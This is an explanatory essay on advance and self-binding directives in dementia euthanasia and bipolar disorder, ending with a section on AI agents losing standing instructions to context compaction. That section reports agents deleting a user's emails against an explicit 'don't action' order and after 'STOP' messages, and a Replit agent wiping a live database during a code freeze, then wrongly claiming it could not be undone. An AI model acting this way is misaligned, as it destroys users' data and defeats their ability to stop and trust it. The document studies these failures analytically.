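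Dworkin tested this with the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. He imagined that she had earlier written a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness, or even asking to be killed. Dworkin admitted that people might find it unforgivable to let such a contented woman die, and might have other good reasons to keep her alive. But he insisted that keeping her alive would violate her autonomy.

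In one hypothetical case, a retired accountant wrote that he wanted no antibiotics if he became severely demented. He now has severe dementia and pneumonia. He smiles at visitors and enjoys the nursing home's piano. On Dworkin's view, the man's doctors should keep him comfortable and withhold the antibiotics.

In the Dutch case, Mrs Cornel clearly had a critical interest in her life not ending as her mother's had, and on the first reading of her directive Dworkin would support Arends. On the second reading, she cared about making the decision herself, and a doctor who made it for her would have violated the autonomy Dworkin wanted to protect. Because his theory gives great authority to what she decided, misreading her decision is a more serious mistake under it.

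The philosopher Emily Walsh challenges the assumption that people who write directives know enough to decide. As Wijsbek and Nys explain, she argues that dementia is a "transformative experience", which changes both a person's life and how she judges it. Healthy people expect dementia to be horrible, but once they have it they may enjoy television programmes they would previously have despised. Patients who become physically disabled often revise their earlier views similarly.

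Wijsbek and Nys reply that people can learn much about dementia by watching relatives who have it, as Mrs Cornel did. They also quote the Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that being happy with the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror for him. Wijsbek and Nys argue that a wheelchair user who discovers that life is good has reconsidered her values, whereas a person with severe dementia can no longer reconsider them. Den Hartogh likewise holds that someone with dementia has lost sight of her values without revoking them. This argument is persuasive for an author who considered being happily demented and rejected it. It is less persuasive for someone like the accountant if he pictured only misery, because his refusal may then rest on a factual mistake rather than on his values.

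### What the present patient still has

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She thought he had undervalued what matters to the patient now, since Margo can still gain from treatment and lose by dying, whatever she once wrote. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape to the end. She added that people who write directives rarely receive the information that doctors must give patients who are deciding about current treatment.

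Dresser's view favours giving the accountant antibiotics, since they could restore him to a life he enjoys. In Mrs Cornel's case, the patient's daily experience is decisive on this view, so it supports Arends only if the bad hours far outweighed the calm mornings and nothing else could relieve them. Arends had tried medication, and the doctors she consulted agreed that the suffering was unbearable. But Mrs Cornel said twenty times a day that she wanted to die and refused when asked directly, and a doctor following Dresser would still have to take both seriously.

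Wijsbek and Nys object that experiential interests give a patient reason to have good experiences while she is alive, but no reason to go on living. This is hard to accept, because a vet who cures a contented dog of pneumonia seems to do the dog some good, although the dog has no view about how its life should go. If so, the accountant's pleasure in the piano is a reason to treat him, which may or may not outweigh his refusal.

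In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed both sides' picture of the patient. Dworkin assumed that people with dementia soon lose the ability to form critical interests because they can't see their lives as a whole. Jaworska argued that people can value something without seeing their lives this way. A person who merely wants something would not mind losing the desire, but a person who values it thinks she would be wrong to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on it. Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this sense, even if they need help to act on their values. For Jaworska, such a patient still has a basic form of autonomy, and respecting it means attending to what she values now.

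Arends asked whether Mrs Cornel understood euthanasia. A doctor following Jaworska's argument would also ask what the patient still cared about, and there were some signs. Mrs Cornel wanted her "pupils" to behave, searched for her husband every night and was ashamed when someone found that she had soiled a floor. These may have been remnants of habit, but they may also show that she still valued order, her marriage and her dignity. If so, her present values were close to those in her directive, and life in the nursing home was frustrating them. That would give Arends more support than Dworkin's theory alone, though it would also make it harder to justify not telling her.

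Jaworska's test requires more detail about the accountant than "seems happy". If he insists on helping the cook every morning because he thinks people should be useful, he values something, and that is a reason to keep him alive. If he only enjoys sounds and warmth, her argument for overriding his refusal doesn't apply, and his doctors must again choose between Dworkin's view and Dresser's. The test's weakness is that carers would often have to guess which description is right.

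### Whether the patient is still the author

A more radical objection is that severe dementia might leave a different person, whom the directive has no authority to bind. It draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity. On a simple version of the theory, someone today is the same person as someone in the past only if enough memories, intentions and other psychological links connect them. Severe dementia destroys most of these links. If the accountant is now someone else, the man who signed the directive had no more right to refuse antibiotics for him than for a stranger.

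Wijsbek and Nys agree that Mrs Cornel was no longer the same person, and perhaps not a person at all in the philosophical sense of a being with memory, reason and self-control. But they deny that she was a new individual. They argue that a human being exists before she becomes a person in this sense and can go on existing after she stops being one, so she remains the same individual for biological reasons. Otherwise, a new human being would come into existence every time someone's dementia became severe enough. The woman with dementia was the same individual her family worried about and whose future Mrs Cornel had tried to control.

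Den Hartogh replies, according to Asscher and van de Vathorst, that the patient is the same character in one continuing life story, and that many people write these directives because they don't want that story to end in a nursing home with severe dementia. Asscher and van de Vathorst add that the law has to assume the patient is the same person who wrote the directive, since no advance directive could be valid otherwise.

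These replies defeat the claim that the author has no connection with the patient. They don't establish how much authority the author has, because being the same individual doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide everything about her own future. A weaker objection therefore survives, because psychological links fade gradually and an earlier decision's authority might fade with them. Some philosophers accept a sliding scale of this kind, on which a patient's present experience can count for more in some cases. Dworkin rejected such compromises because he thought overriding an autonomous decision was tyranny even when kindly meant.

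In the Dutch case, the strong version of the objection would mean that Arends killed a woman who had never made a considered request. The weaker version gives Mrs Cornel's directive considerable weight, because she had confirmed it only fifteen months earlier and her distress was consistent with the fear that led her to write it. The weaker version would give less weight to the accountant's refusal if he had signed it twenty years ago and remembered nothing of the life he was trying to protect.

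### Refusing treatment and requesting death

Dworkin treated Margo's imagined refusal of treatment and her imagined request to be killed as tests of the same principle. Wijsbek and Nys think he should have separated them. They argue that treating a patient against her will violates her autonomy but declining to kill her does not, because no patient has a right to be killed by a doctor and no country has ever required doctors to do so. They would therefore follow a patient's earlier refusal of treatment even if she is now contented, but they accept that a doctor asked to end her life faces a painful dilemma.

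Dutch practice makes a similar distinction. *No (true) right to die* reports that directives refusing treatment are largely accepted in the Netherlands, while euthanasia on the basis of a directive is much more controversial. Because the law requires unbearable suffering, Asscher and van de Vathorst conclude that a doctor can follow a euthanasia directive only if the patient's earlier and current interests agree. Margo could not have had euthanasia there, whatever she had written. The accountant's refusal of antibiotics would count even if he were not suffering. In England too, his doctors would have to follow a valid and applicable refusal unless he had done something clearly inconsistent with it.

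The distinction between refusing treatment and requesting euthanasia matters less to a happy patient who dies either way. Dresser's argument that Margo has something to lose applies as much to death from untreated pneumonia as to death by injection. And giving antibiotics to a man who takes them willingly is not much like forcing treatment on someone who resists. Still, a second person must agree to carry out a request for euthanasia, and can decline after seeing the patient as she is now. A binding refusal has no such check, so it is more important that the person who wrote it considered that they might be happy with dementia.

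Asscher and van de Vathorst go further than Dutch law, arguing that doctors should morally be able to follow a euthanasia directive even if the patient is not noticeably suffering. They reason that she decided, while competent, which of her interests should come first. They expect few doctors to agree. Before the trial, 220 Dutch doctors placed a newspaper advertisement saying that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of what was happening.

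### Dutch practice since the ruling

After the judgments, the review committees revised their guidance on written requests in the *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to their code of practice. Doctors gained more legal room to follow a directive, but few have used it. Buijsen reports that 947 patients with dementia had euthanasia from 2012 to 2019, 14 of them on the basis of a directive. In 2022, six cases were based on a directive, compared with 282 in which the patient still had capacity. In 2023 the figures were eight and 328, according to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

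The total number of euthanasia cases among patients with dementia has risen much faster, from 170 in 2020 to 499 in 2025, according to NL Times' *Euthanasia for patients with dementia nearly triples since 2020*. Only seven of the 499 patients had lost capacity. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the review committees' annual report, counts 10,341 euthanasia cases for all conditions that year, so these seven were fewer than one in a thousand.

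The figures leave out requests that doctors turned down, which the committees do not record. *2025 in beeld* (2026), from Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, an organisation that advises doctors on euthanasia, describes one such request. The children of a nursing-home patient with dementia pressed for euthanasia because their mother had a directive and had never wanted to live like this. Her doctor saw no current suffering and told an adviser that she was lying comfortably in bed. The adviser supported his decision not to proceed.

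*Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examined fourteen cases in which doctors acted on a directive. Those involved considered the patient's earlier wishes, her present expressions and her visible suffering, and they thought it important that everyone agreed. This approach is closer to the Supreme Court's terms than to Dworkin's or Dresser's theory. Because agreement matters, a patient whose family or doctors disagree may not get what she asked for, however clearly she wrote it.

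People with dementia who cannot count on a doctor to act on their directive later may decide to die sooner. The Dutchman Jaap Breugem, whose case NL Times reports, had euthanasia in November 2025 while he could still ask for it himself. A person in his position gives up months or years that he might have enjoyed. A more reliable directive would let him wait, but it would also make it more likely that a doctor ends the life of a patient who has come to enjoy living with dementia.

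### Advance requests in Quebec

Since 30 October 2024, people in Quebec have been able to consent in advance to medical aid in dying, to be carried out once they can no longer consent to care. *Advance request for medical aid in dying* (2024), by L'Appui, a Quebec organisation for family caregivers, stresses that strict rules govern these requests. Canada's federal criminal law still does not allow them. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* says that the federal government opened a national conversation about the issue in autumn 2024 and later published a report on it that made no recommendations or commitments.

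The Gentle Light, a news summary site, reports that Quebec has approved more than 2,100 advance requests. The figure is unconfirmed and does not count deaths. Most people who make a request will presumably not meet their own conditions for some time, so there is little evidence yet of how Quebec's doctors will treat a patient who has met them and seems content.

Sandra Demontigny, a Quebec woman who has signed a request, told the Canadian radio station CKOM that her conditions include her ability to remember her children, though she has kept most of them private. This condition is more specific than "when I consider the time right", and a doctor can check it. But memory in dementia varies from day to day, and Mrs Cornel recognised her husband while mistaking other people for him. Someone will have to decide how often Demontigny must fail to know her children before the condition is met, and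 what to do if she is pleased to see them anyway.

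## Self-binding directives in psychiatry

A patient with severe dementia never recovers enough to say whether her doctors were right to follow her directive. People with *bipolar disorder*, who have episodes of mania and usually depression, often recover fully between them, and some have been through the cycle many times. Someone in a manic episode may sleep little, spend wildly and feel elated, without her usual doubts and inhibitions. She is often sure she is well, so she refuses treatment when it could still prevent most of the damage.

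In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen (2015) describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who had been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family can recognise the start of an episode, but P then refuses treatment and seems in control, so clinicians usually judge that he falls below the threshold for compulsory treatment. By the time he reaches it, he has already done the damage. When he is well, P asks clinicians to detain him as soon as the signs appear, although he hates being detained.

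In a *self-binding directive*, also called a Ulysses contract, a person asks doctors to treat her in a future crisis even if she refuses at the time. The second name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their destruction, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begs them to let him go.

Psychiatric patients can also leave less drastic instructions. A patient can write and sign an ordinary psychiatric directive alone, or agree and sign a *joint crisis plan* with her treatment team. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study by Potthoff and colleagues, explains that a self-binding directive, which both sides also sign, differs from these in two ways. The patient consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment, and she cannot revoke this consent in the circumstances it covers.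 P, for example, would probably cancel his directive while manic if he could.

In most of medicine, a refusal is the strongest instruction a patient can leave, but mental health law can override it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch patients have been able to make binding advance refusals since 1995. But doctors can treat a patient despite such a refusal if a mental disorder makes her a danger to herself or others. Gergel and Owen describe a similar exception in England. P has the opposite problem, because he wants treatment that the law does not yet allow anyone to force on him.

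### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. According to Gergel and Owen, patients' organisations had asked for one because they thought reforms in 1994 had made compulsory treatment available too late. The legislature added self-binding directives to the law on psychiatric admissions in 2008.

Gergel and Owen cite a directive that a woman with bipolar disorder made under these rules. It authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if she showed at least two of eight warning signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglecting herself, and a generally rejecting attitude. They read the 2008 rules as allowing detention and treatment on the basis of these signs, without anyone having to establish that she had lost capacity.

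A new Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care replaced these rules on 1 January 2020. The procedure now works as follows:

1. A patient aged 16 or over, who has capacity, writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care.
2. They describe the circumstances in which she should receive compulsory care, what care she should receive, how long it may last and when it must stop. They also set an expiry date for the directive and list the relatives to contact.
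3. An independent doctor or other approved expert assesses whether she has capacity.
4. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign. The director sends copies to several people, including the public prosecutor.
5. When the clinician thinks that the circumstances have arisen, a psychiatrist examines the patient and the prosecutor applies to a judge.
6. If the judge grants the authorisation, staff may give the care described in the directive.

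The law lets the patient change or withdraw the directive only by repeating the drafting steps, including the capacity assessment and the signatures. This prevents her from revoking it during a crisis but allows her to do so when she is well.

Compulsory care can include medication, seclusion, limits on visitors and admission to hospital. The 2020 law no longer ties compulsory care to a hospital stay, so a patient can agree in advance to receive medication at home. It also abolished the separate procedure that the 2008 rules had created for self-binding directives. Clinicians now apply for the same authorisation as for any other compulsory care, although they will already have done some of the paperwork.

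Even with this simplification, the directives can be slow to use. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of the Netherlands with two other European countries, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks. P's episodes last a few months each, and he wants treatment at the very beginning, so a wait that long would be too late for him.

### Why few people have one

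Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands between February 2020 and October 2021. Thirteen were professionals who had treated patients with self-binding directives, seven were patients who had a directive, and one was a policy expert. The researchers describe completion rates as very low, and could find only seven patients despite great effort.

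Interviewees gave several reasons why self-binding directives are not used more. Many professionals know little or nothing about them, so they don't suggest them to patients. One patient was shocked to learn that the option had existed for years. Drafting a directive takes time that clinicians may not have, and some patients lack the motivation or insight to work through it. Professionals who had experienced court delays with one directive were reluctant to help with another. The law also provides for a "care card", which records a patient's wishes without legal force, and some clinicians may see no need for a self-binding directive as well.

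Those who did complete a directive could not be sure that anyone would follow it. One patient had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team did not tell the ward about her directive until a week later. Others worried that a crisis would develop too fast, that the hospital they had chosen would have no bed, or that the drug they preferred would be unavailable. Most of these problems also affect living wills, but a patient who has agreed to be locked up on certain terms may feel especially betrayed if staff forget those terms when they lock her up.

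Patients and professionals still thought the directives worthwhile. They said drafting one gave patients more control, improved their relationship with the clinical team and made compulsory care less humiliating. The policy expert said that simply having a directive had given some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. This evidence comes from people who had chosen to use self-binding directives, and three of the seven patients also worked for mental health institutions. Patients who had considered a directive and decided against it might have been much less positive.

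The German study consisted of interviews with six patients, six relatives and five professionals, and a focus group with five researchers. Germany has no specific law on self-binding directives, so the participants were judging the idea without having used such directives. Van Melle and colleagues report that this study and a British one found similar benefits, but also identified the risks that others might influence the patient, that staff might misread the directive, and that narrow instructions might leave doctors too little freedom.

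The official evaluation of the Dutch law, completed in October 2022, covered compulsory care in general. According to the government's explanatory memorandum to a draft bill, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the evaluators concluded that the law had not yet done enough to achieve its aims. Practitioners found its procedures too long and complex. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025) similarly argues that rules meant to increase patients' autonomy have also increased the bureaucracy they face.

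The draft bill would give self-binding directives a shorter procedure. According to *Memorie van toelichting*, the part of the memorandum that explains each article, a judge would rule within three working days of receiving the application. The clinician could start treatment once the prosecutor had applied, without waiting for the ruling. Van Melle and colleagues favour an even faster procedure, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

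The proposed procedure might still start too late for someone like P. The clinician would have to confirm that the patient meets the usual criteria for compulsory care, including "serious harm", which the memorandum explains as a substantial risk that she will harm herself or others. A psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues that he valued his patient's directive because it allowed treatment before the patient met that test. Under the draft, clinicians could intervene that early only if they interpreted "substantial risk" broadly enough to cover an episode that has barely begun.

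### What people with bipolar disorder think of the idea

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) used an internet survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in late 2017. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent thought it was a bad idea.

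The researchers also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. They excluded 56 explanations because it was unclear whether the person had understood the idea, which left 565. Many people gave more than one reason.

| Reason given | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I am unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I am unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
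| Directives are hard to write or apply properly | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Loss of rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters mostly cited changes in their judgement, and much less often the damage they do. Many described a definite shift from thinking clearly to being unable to decide, and some said they became a different person. One already used a self-binding arrangement and felt that giving staff permission to detain her "gives back the power to me". Detention did not seem to turn people against the idea, as 36 per cent of supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 per cent of opponents.

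The opponents disagreed with each other. Some worried about binding the patient, because they thought a person in crisis should have the final say, even if she decides badly. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". But most of the few who feared practical harm had almost the opposite worry, about binding clinicians. They wanted doctors to have more discretion, because an old plan might stop doctors from giving the treatment a patient needed now. One gave the example of someone who had written that she wanted to stay at home and was now clearly dangerous.

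The survey's wording may explain why they read it this way. It asked whether a person's care plan should be respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode", without mentioning force or detention. It also began by saying that some people thought this was a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. The 77 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of support for compulsory treatment than it appears.

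Bipolar UK sent the survey to 20,134 people, but only 5.6 per cent completed it, including carers. Those who explained their views were mostly white British women and were well educated. Still, hundreds of people with bipolar disorder wrote that they wanted others to overrule them in a crisis, so doctors and relatives aren't the only ones who want self-binding directives.

### Overriding someone who can still decide

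Ethicists and lawyers have worried most that staff may use the directive too early. A patient with capacity can normally refuse treatment whatever she wrote earlier, and English law lets her withdraw an advance refusal while she has capacity. If staff use a directive to deny this right to someone who is merely cheerful and talkative, they take her less seriously than other patients because of her psychiatric diagnosis.

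Gergel and Owen try to avoid this by making compulsory treatment depend on capacity. In their proposal, if the warning signs appear, staff offer the treatment that the patient agreed to. If she refuses, they immediately assess her capacity, using what she wrote about her earlier episodes. They can compel her only if she has lost capacity, and if she still has it, she can refuse the treatment and cancel the directive.

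This proposal is useful for the period after a patient has lost capacity but before she is dangerous enough for ordinary mental health law to apply. Such a period may not always exist. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, but those people were already ill enough to be in hospital. P's own request covers times when he still seems "to have some control". An assessor might well find that he has capacity at that point, and he would then be left to get worse, as he is now.

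Gergel and Owen answer that the assessor should not judge P by a single conversation. Capacity requires being able to apply information to oneself, and mania often damages this ability while leaving a person articulate. P's warning signs include fast speech, "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. A stranger would see nothing alarming in the philosophical talk, but someone who had read P's directive would know what had followed it before. However, the assessor might just tick off the signs without assessing P's capacity. P would then have defined his own incapacity in advance, and the assessment would not work as a safeguard.

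The choice of signs matters even more if, as in the 2008 Dutch example, they can trigger treatment by themselves. Suppose each of eight signs independently has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a fortnight when the patient is well. At least two would appear in about 19 per cent of such fortnights, and at least four in only 0.5 per cent. Real signs are not independent, since someone giving a party will both invite people and spend money. Requiring more signs reduces false alarms but also delays treatment in a real episode, and the directive was meant to prevent that delay.

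Staff also miss episodes that have begun. One of the Dutch patients said her sister rang staff to report that the patient was becoming ill. They replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that her sister had been right. Another patient said her directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and that it was hard to tell when this became the start of mania.

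Patients seem to worry less than ethicists about premature use. Only 12 of the 565 people in the UK survey mentioned a concern that a directive might be used before the person had definitely lost capacity. Gergel and colleagues take this as a sign that people expect the loss of capacity to be obvious. However, the answers were short and nobody had asked about this directly, so many people may not have thought of it.

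### Pressure and disability rights

A clinician who can detain a patient has more power than she does when they draft a directive about detention. She may agree to it to please her psychiatrist or in the hope of leaving hospital sooner. The independent doctor in the Dutch procedure checks whether she can understand her decision, but this does not establish whether she felt free to make a different one. Her clinician must also tell her that a relative or an independent patient adviser can help her, but she has to take up the offer.

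Relatives can protect a patient from pressure or add to it. Van Melle and colleagues' interviewees valued relatives because they often notice the first signs. One psychologist described a case in which a patient's partner and her clinicians could check each other's influence. Gergel and Owen would not give relatives a formal part in drafting or enforcing the directive. They point out that relatives can also apply pressure, and that a manic patient may turn against whoever helped to have her detained. One opponent in the UK survey feared being bound by a plan because her family was "very controlling".

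The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects mental capacity assessments and has called for an end to all involuntary treatment. It also says that people with disabilities have the right to plan ahead. These positions conflict when someone makes a self-binding directive, because it is a plan for their own involuntary treatment.

Gergel and colleagues argue that their survey challenges the committee, because so many people with bipolar disorder accept that they lose the ability to decide and want others to step in when that happens. The survey shows that the committee cannot claim to speak for everyone with a disability, but it can't establish that compulsory treatment is compatible with human rights, since a majority cannot give up a right on behalf of the minority who value it. The best reply is that nobody has to sign a self-binding directive. That reply holds only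 while signing is really optional, and a hospital that expected every patient with bipolar disorder to have a directive would undermine it.

### Whether the earlier self is the authentic one

The political theorist Jon Elster made the Ulysses story a standard example of rational self-control in 1979. He had also used it to explain why societies adopt constitutions, but by 2000 he had changed his mind about that comparison, because the people who write a constitution are often binding others rather than themselves. A critic can raise the same doubt about P. If the well man and the manic man want different things, it may be more accurate to say that one is controlling the other.

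Gergel and Owen accept that P's values change when he is manic, but not that he becomes another person. He still knows who he is and remembers earlier episodes. They also distinguish his case from ordinary weakness of will, such as that of a spender who opens a savings account that penalizes early withdrawals. The spender feels both desires at once and can still be persuaded, whereas P in an episode has lost sight of his usual priorities. They conclude that his true self is the one with the values he has held most consistently over time.

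Consistency over time is not a reliable guide to authenticity. Being depressed for most of every year does not make a woman's wish to die an expression of her true self. Some people value their mania. One opponent in the UK survey wrote that when she was manic she was happy and productive and made important changes in her life, and that her depressions were far more destructive. She expected a psychiatrist to press her to include mania in her directive. A directive that covered only depression might suit her, if her psychiatrist agreed to sign it.

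A better argument for giving the well person authority is that she has to live with what happened. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about a patient who could never again compare her life before and after she became ill. P can make that comparison every time he recovers, and he has repeated the same request for three years. Not everyone is grateful after recovering, though. Gergel and colleagues note only that "a substantial proportion" of patients in earlier studies came to regard their involuntary treatment as justified.

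The argument is weaker for conditions without such distinct episodes. Some patients with *borderline personality disorder*, which is marked by intense, unstable emotions and often self-harm, ask for compulsory care because they do not trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. In 2020 the Swedish researchers Antoinette Lundahl, Gert Helgesson and Niklas Juth argued that doctors should not use Ulysses contracts for this group. They thought it too uncertain whether compulsory care helps these patients and whether the patients lack capacity when they refuse it. Their emotions can also change within hours, which makes it harder to identify a settled, well period for writing the directive or a definite episode for applying it. These patients have a serious claim to help, but their asking for compulsory care does not show that it would help them.

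### What repeated episodes teach

P knows far more about his next episode than most people know about the situations in their living wills. The woman with pneumonia had to imagine being kept alive by a machine when she signed her directive. P has had about twenty admissions, so he has already experienced mania, locked wards, compulsory treatment and the consequences of starting treatment too late, although his knowledge may be biased.

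A patient who writes a self-binding directive can also correct her mistakes. A living will that refuses life support is usually tested only once, and its author can't revise it if she dies. After an episode of mania, the patient and her clinicians can check whether the signs appeared in the order she expected, whether the medication worked and whether staff intervened too soon. One patient interviewed by van Melle and colleagues said she had learned something from each episode and could now list the drugs she liked and disliked. Her clinicians can compare her account with their own records, which a lawyer drafting a living will cannot do.

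This advantage depends on the next episode resembling the earlier ones. Someone who has been ill only once has little experience to draw on, and a man who was elated in every past episode may be suicidal in the next. A supporter in the UK survey thought that directives should bind people "provided the circumstances have been foreseen". A psychiatrist in the Dutch study expected that a patient's psychosis would differ slightly from the one described in her plan, or that her chosen drug would be unavailable, and that staff would then have to apply for an ordinary court order.

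The Dutch draft bill is strict about such differences. According to *Memorie van toelichting*, neither the medical director nor the prosecutor could depart from the care the patient had agreed to. If the psychiatrist who examined her thought she needed more treatment or a different kind, they would have to consider an ordinary authorisation or an emergency order instead. The patient's consent to one kind of force would not count as consent to another. This protects her from having her directive read too broadly, but it also means that a directive naming only one drug could fail if the pharmacy runs out of it. She can reduce this risk by naming a second choice, which she will probably have after a few episodes.

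## AI agents whose standing instructions were lost or unclear

Clinicians who doubt whether a self-binding directive fits a new episode can check their own records, call a relative or apply to a judge. An AI agent usually has much less information. Its language model chooses each action based on the text that a surrounding program, the *harness*, sends it for that step. An instruction missing from that text cannot guide the next action, however clearly the principal once stated it.

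### How an instruction reaches a later decision

Developers usually put their standing instructions in the *system prompt*, which the harness places before the conversation. Rules for a particular software project often go in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that an agent looks for this file when a session starts and adds its contents to the prompt, where they stay while it works. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes files that specify which commands Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, should run, how it should style code and what workflow it should follow. An agent can also write the first version of the file, so its principal may not have read every rule in it.

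Agents can carry instructions between sessions in *stored memory*, the notes they keep for later use. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an experiment with 30-hour runs, the harness added memory files to the system prompt at the start of each session. It also prompted the agents to revise their files periodically, so an agent could have reworded or deleted an instruction.

A principal can also simply type an instruction into the conversation. This is the easiest method but a fragile one, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe what usually happens when a long task approaches the limit:

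1. The harness pauses the task, typically when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full.
2. It asks a model to summarise the work so far.
3. It discards the older conversation and starts a new one with the summary.
4. The agent continues from there. If the summary left out an instruction, later summaries have nothing to restore it from.

Developers call this *compaction*. Harnesses differ in what they keep besides the summary. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) also keeps the original request and the agent's most recent step. OpenCode, the harness that Salle and colleagues tested, keeps the system prompt but by default replaces everything else with the summary, so the original request is lost unless the summary includes it.

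In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) put the same company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, in different places and compared how often three models broke them before and after compaction. Agents received a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 percentage points |
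| User's standing instruction | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Result returned by a tool | 33 |

The harness in this test summarised the memory entries along with other text. A harness that re-adds memory to the system prompt each session would presumably protect them better, at least from one session to the next.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose that an accountant tells an agent not to delete client files without asking her, and later finds that something has gone wrong. There are four possibilities:

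- The instruction was absent. A summary left it out, and the agent deleted the files.
- The instruction was vague. The agent deleted some draft letters because it was unclear whether drafts counted as client files.
- The agent misapplied the instruction to a new case. It left a virus in place because the infected file was in a client's folder, which the accountant had not considered.
- The instruction was present and the agent disregarded it. The words were in the text sent to the model and plainly covered the files, but it deleted them anyway.

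The second and third are familiar from living wills, and the first resembles a directive that never reaches the hospital. A missing instruction looks the same as a disregarded one, because in both cases the accountant remembers giving a clear order and the files are gone. To tell them apart, someone has to check the text the model received.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, posted that an AI agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, had deleted much of her email (Fortune, 2026). TechBriefly (2026) put the number of deleted messages at more than 200. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

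The programmer Willison reproduced her explanation on his blog. She said the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". If she is right, her test could not have revealed the problem, however long she ran it, because the small inbox never filled the context window.

Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Someone suggested that other instructions telling the agent to be proactive might have caused the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her reply that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed one. If she did miss one, the agent might have followed one standing instruction in violation of another.

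The agent also kept going after Yue tried to stop it. Her screenshots show her sending "Do not do that" at 6.01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, and she then ran to her computer to end the process. Compaction alone cannot explain this, because these orders were new. The model may have received them without acting on them, or the harness may not have passed them on while commands were still running.

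Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation by recreating the task. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and not to act until told. At 100,000 tokens the harness summarised the conversation, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without approval before the summary, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards.

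The comparison is slightly uneven because only the later stage included a message telling the agent to continue. But the summaries are good evidence that the missing instruction mattered. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37 per cent), and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent).

When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One possible reason is that a summary can change the task as well as omit a condition. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email and spam. An agent given both that summary and the restated instruction has two conflicting descriptions of its task.

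### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin said he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He discovered the deletion on the ninth day of trying Replit.

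This looks like a clear case of an agent disregarding an instruction. When Lemkin challenged it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Because it could quote the directive, the words were probably still available to it. But Lemkin's question had already mentioned the freeze, so the agent's agreement that there had been one proves little about what it had received before the deletion.

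The rest of the confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what happened inside it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation described a way to return an app and its database to an earlier state. Replit later recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

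### What summaries leave out

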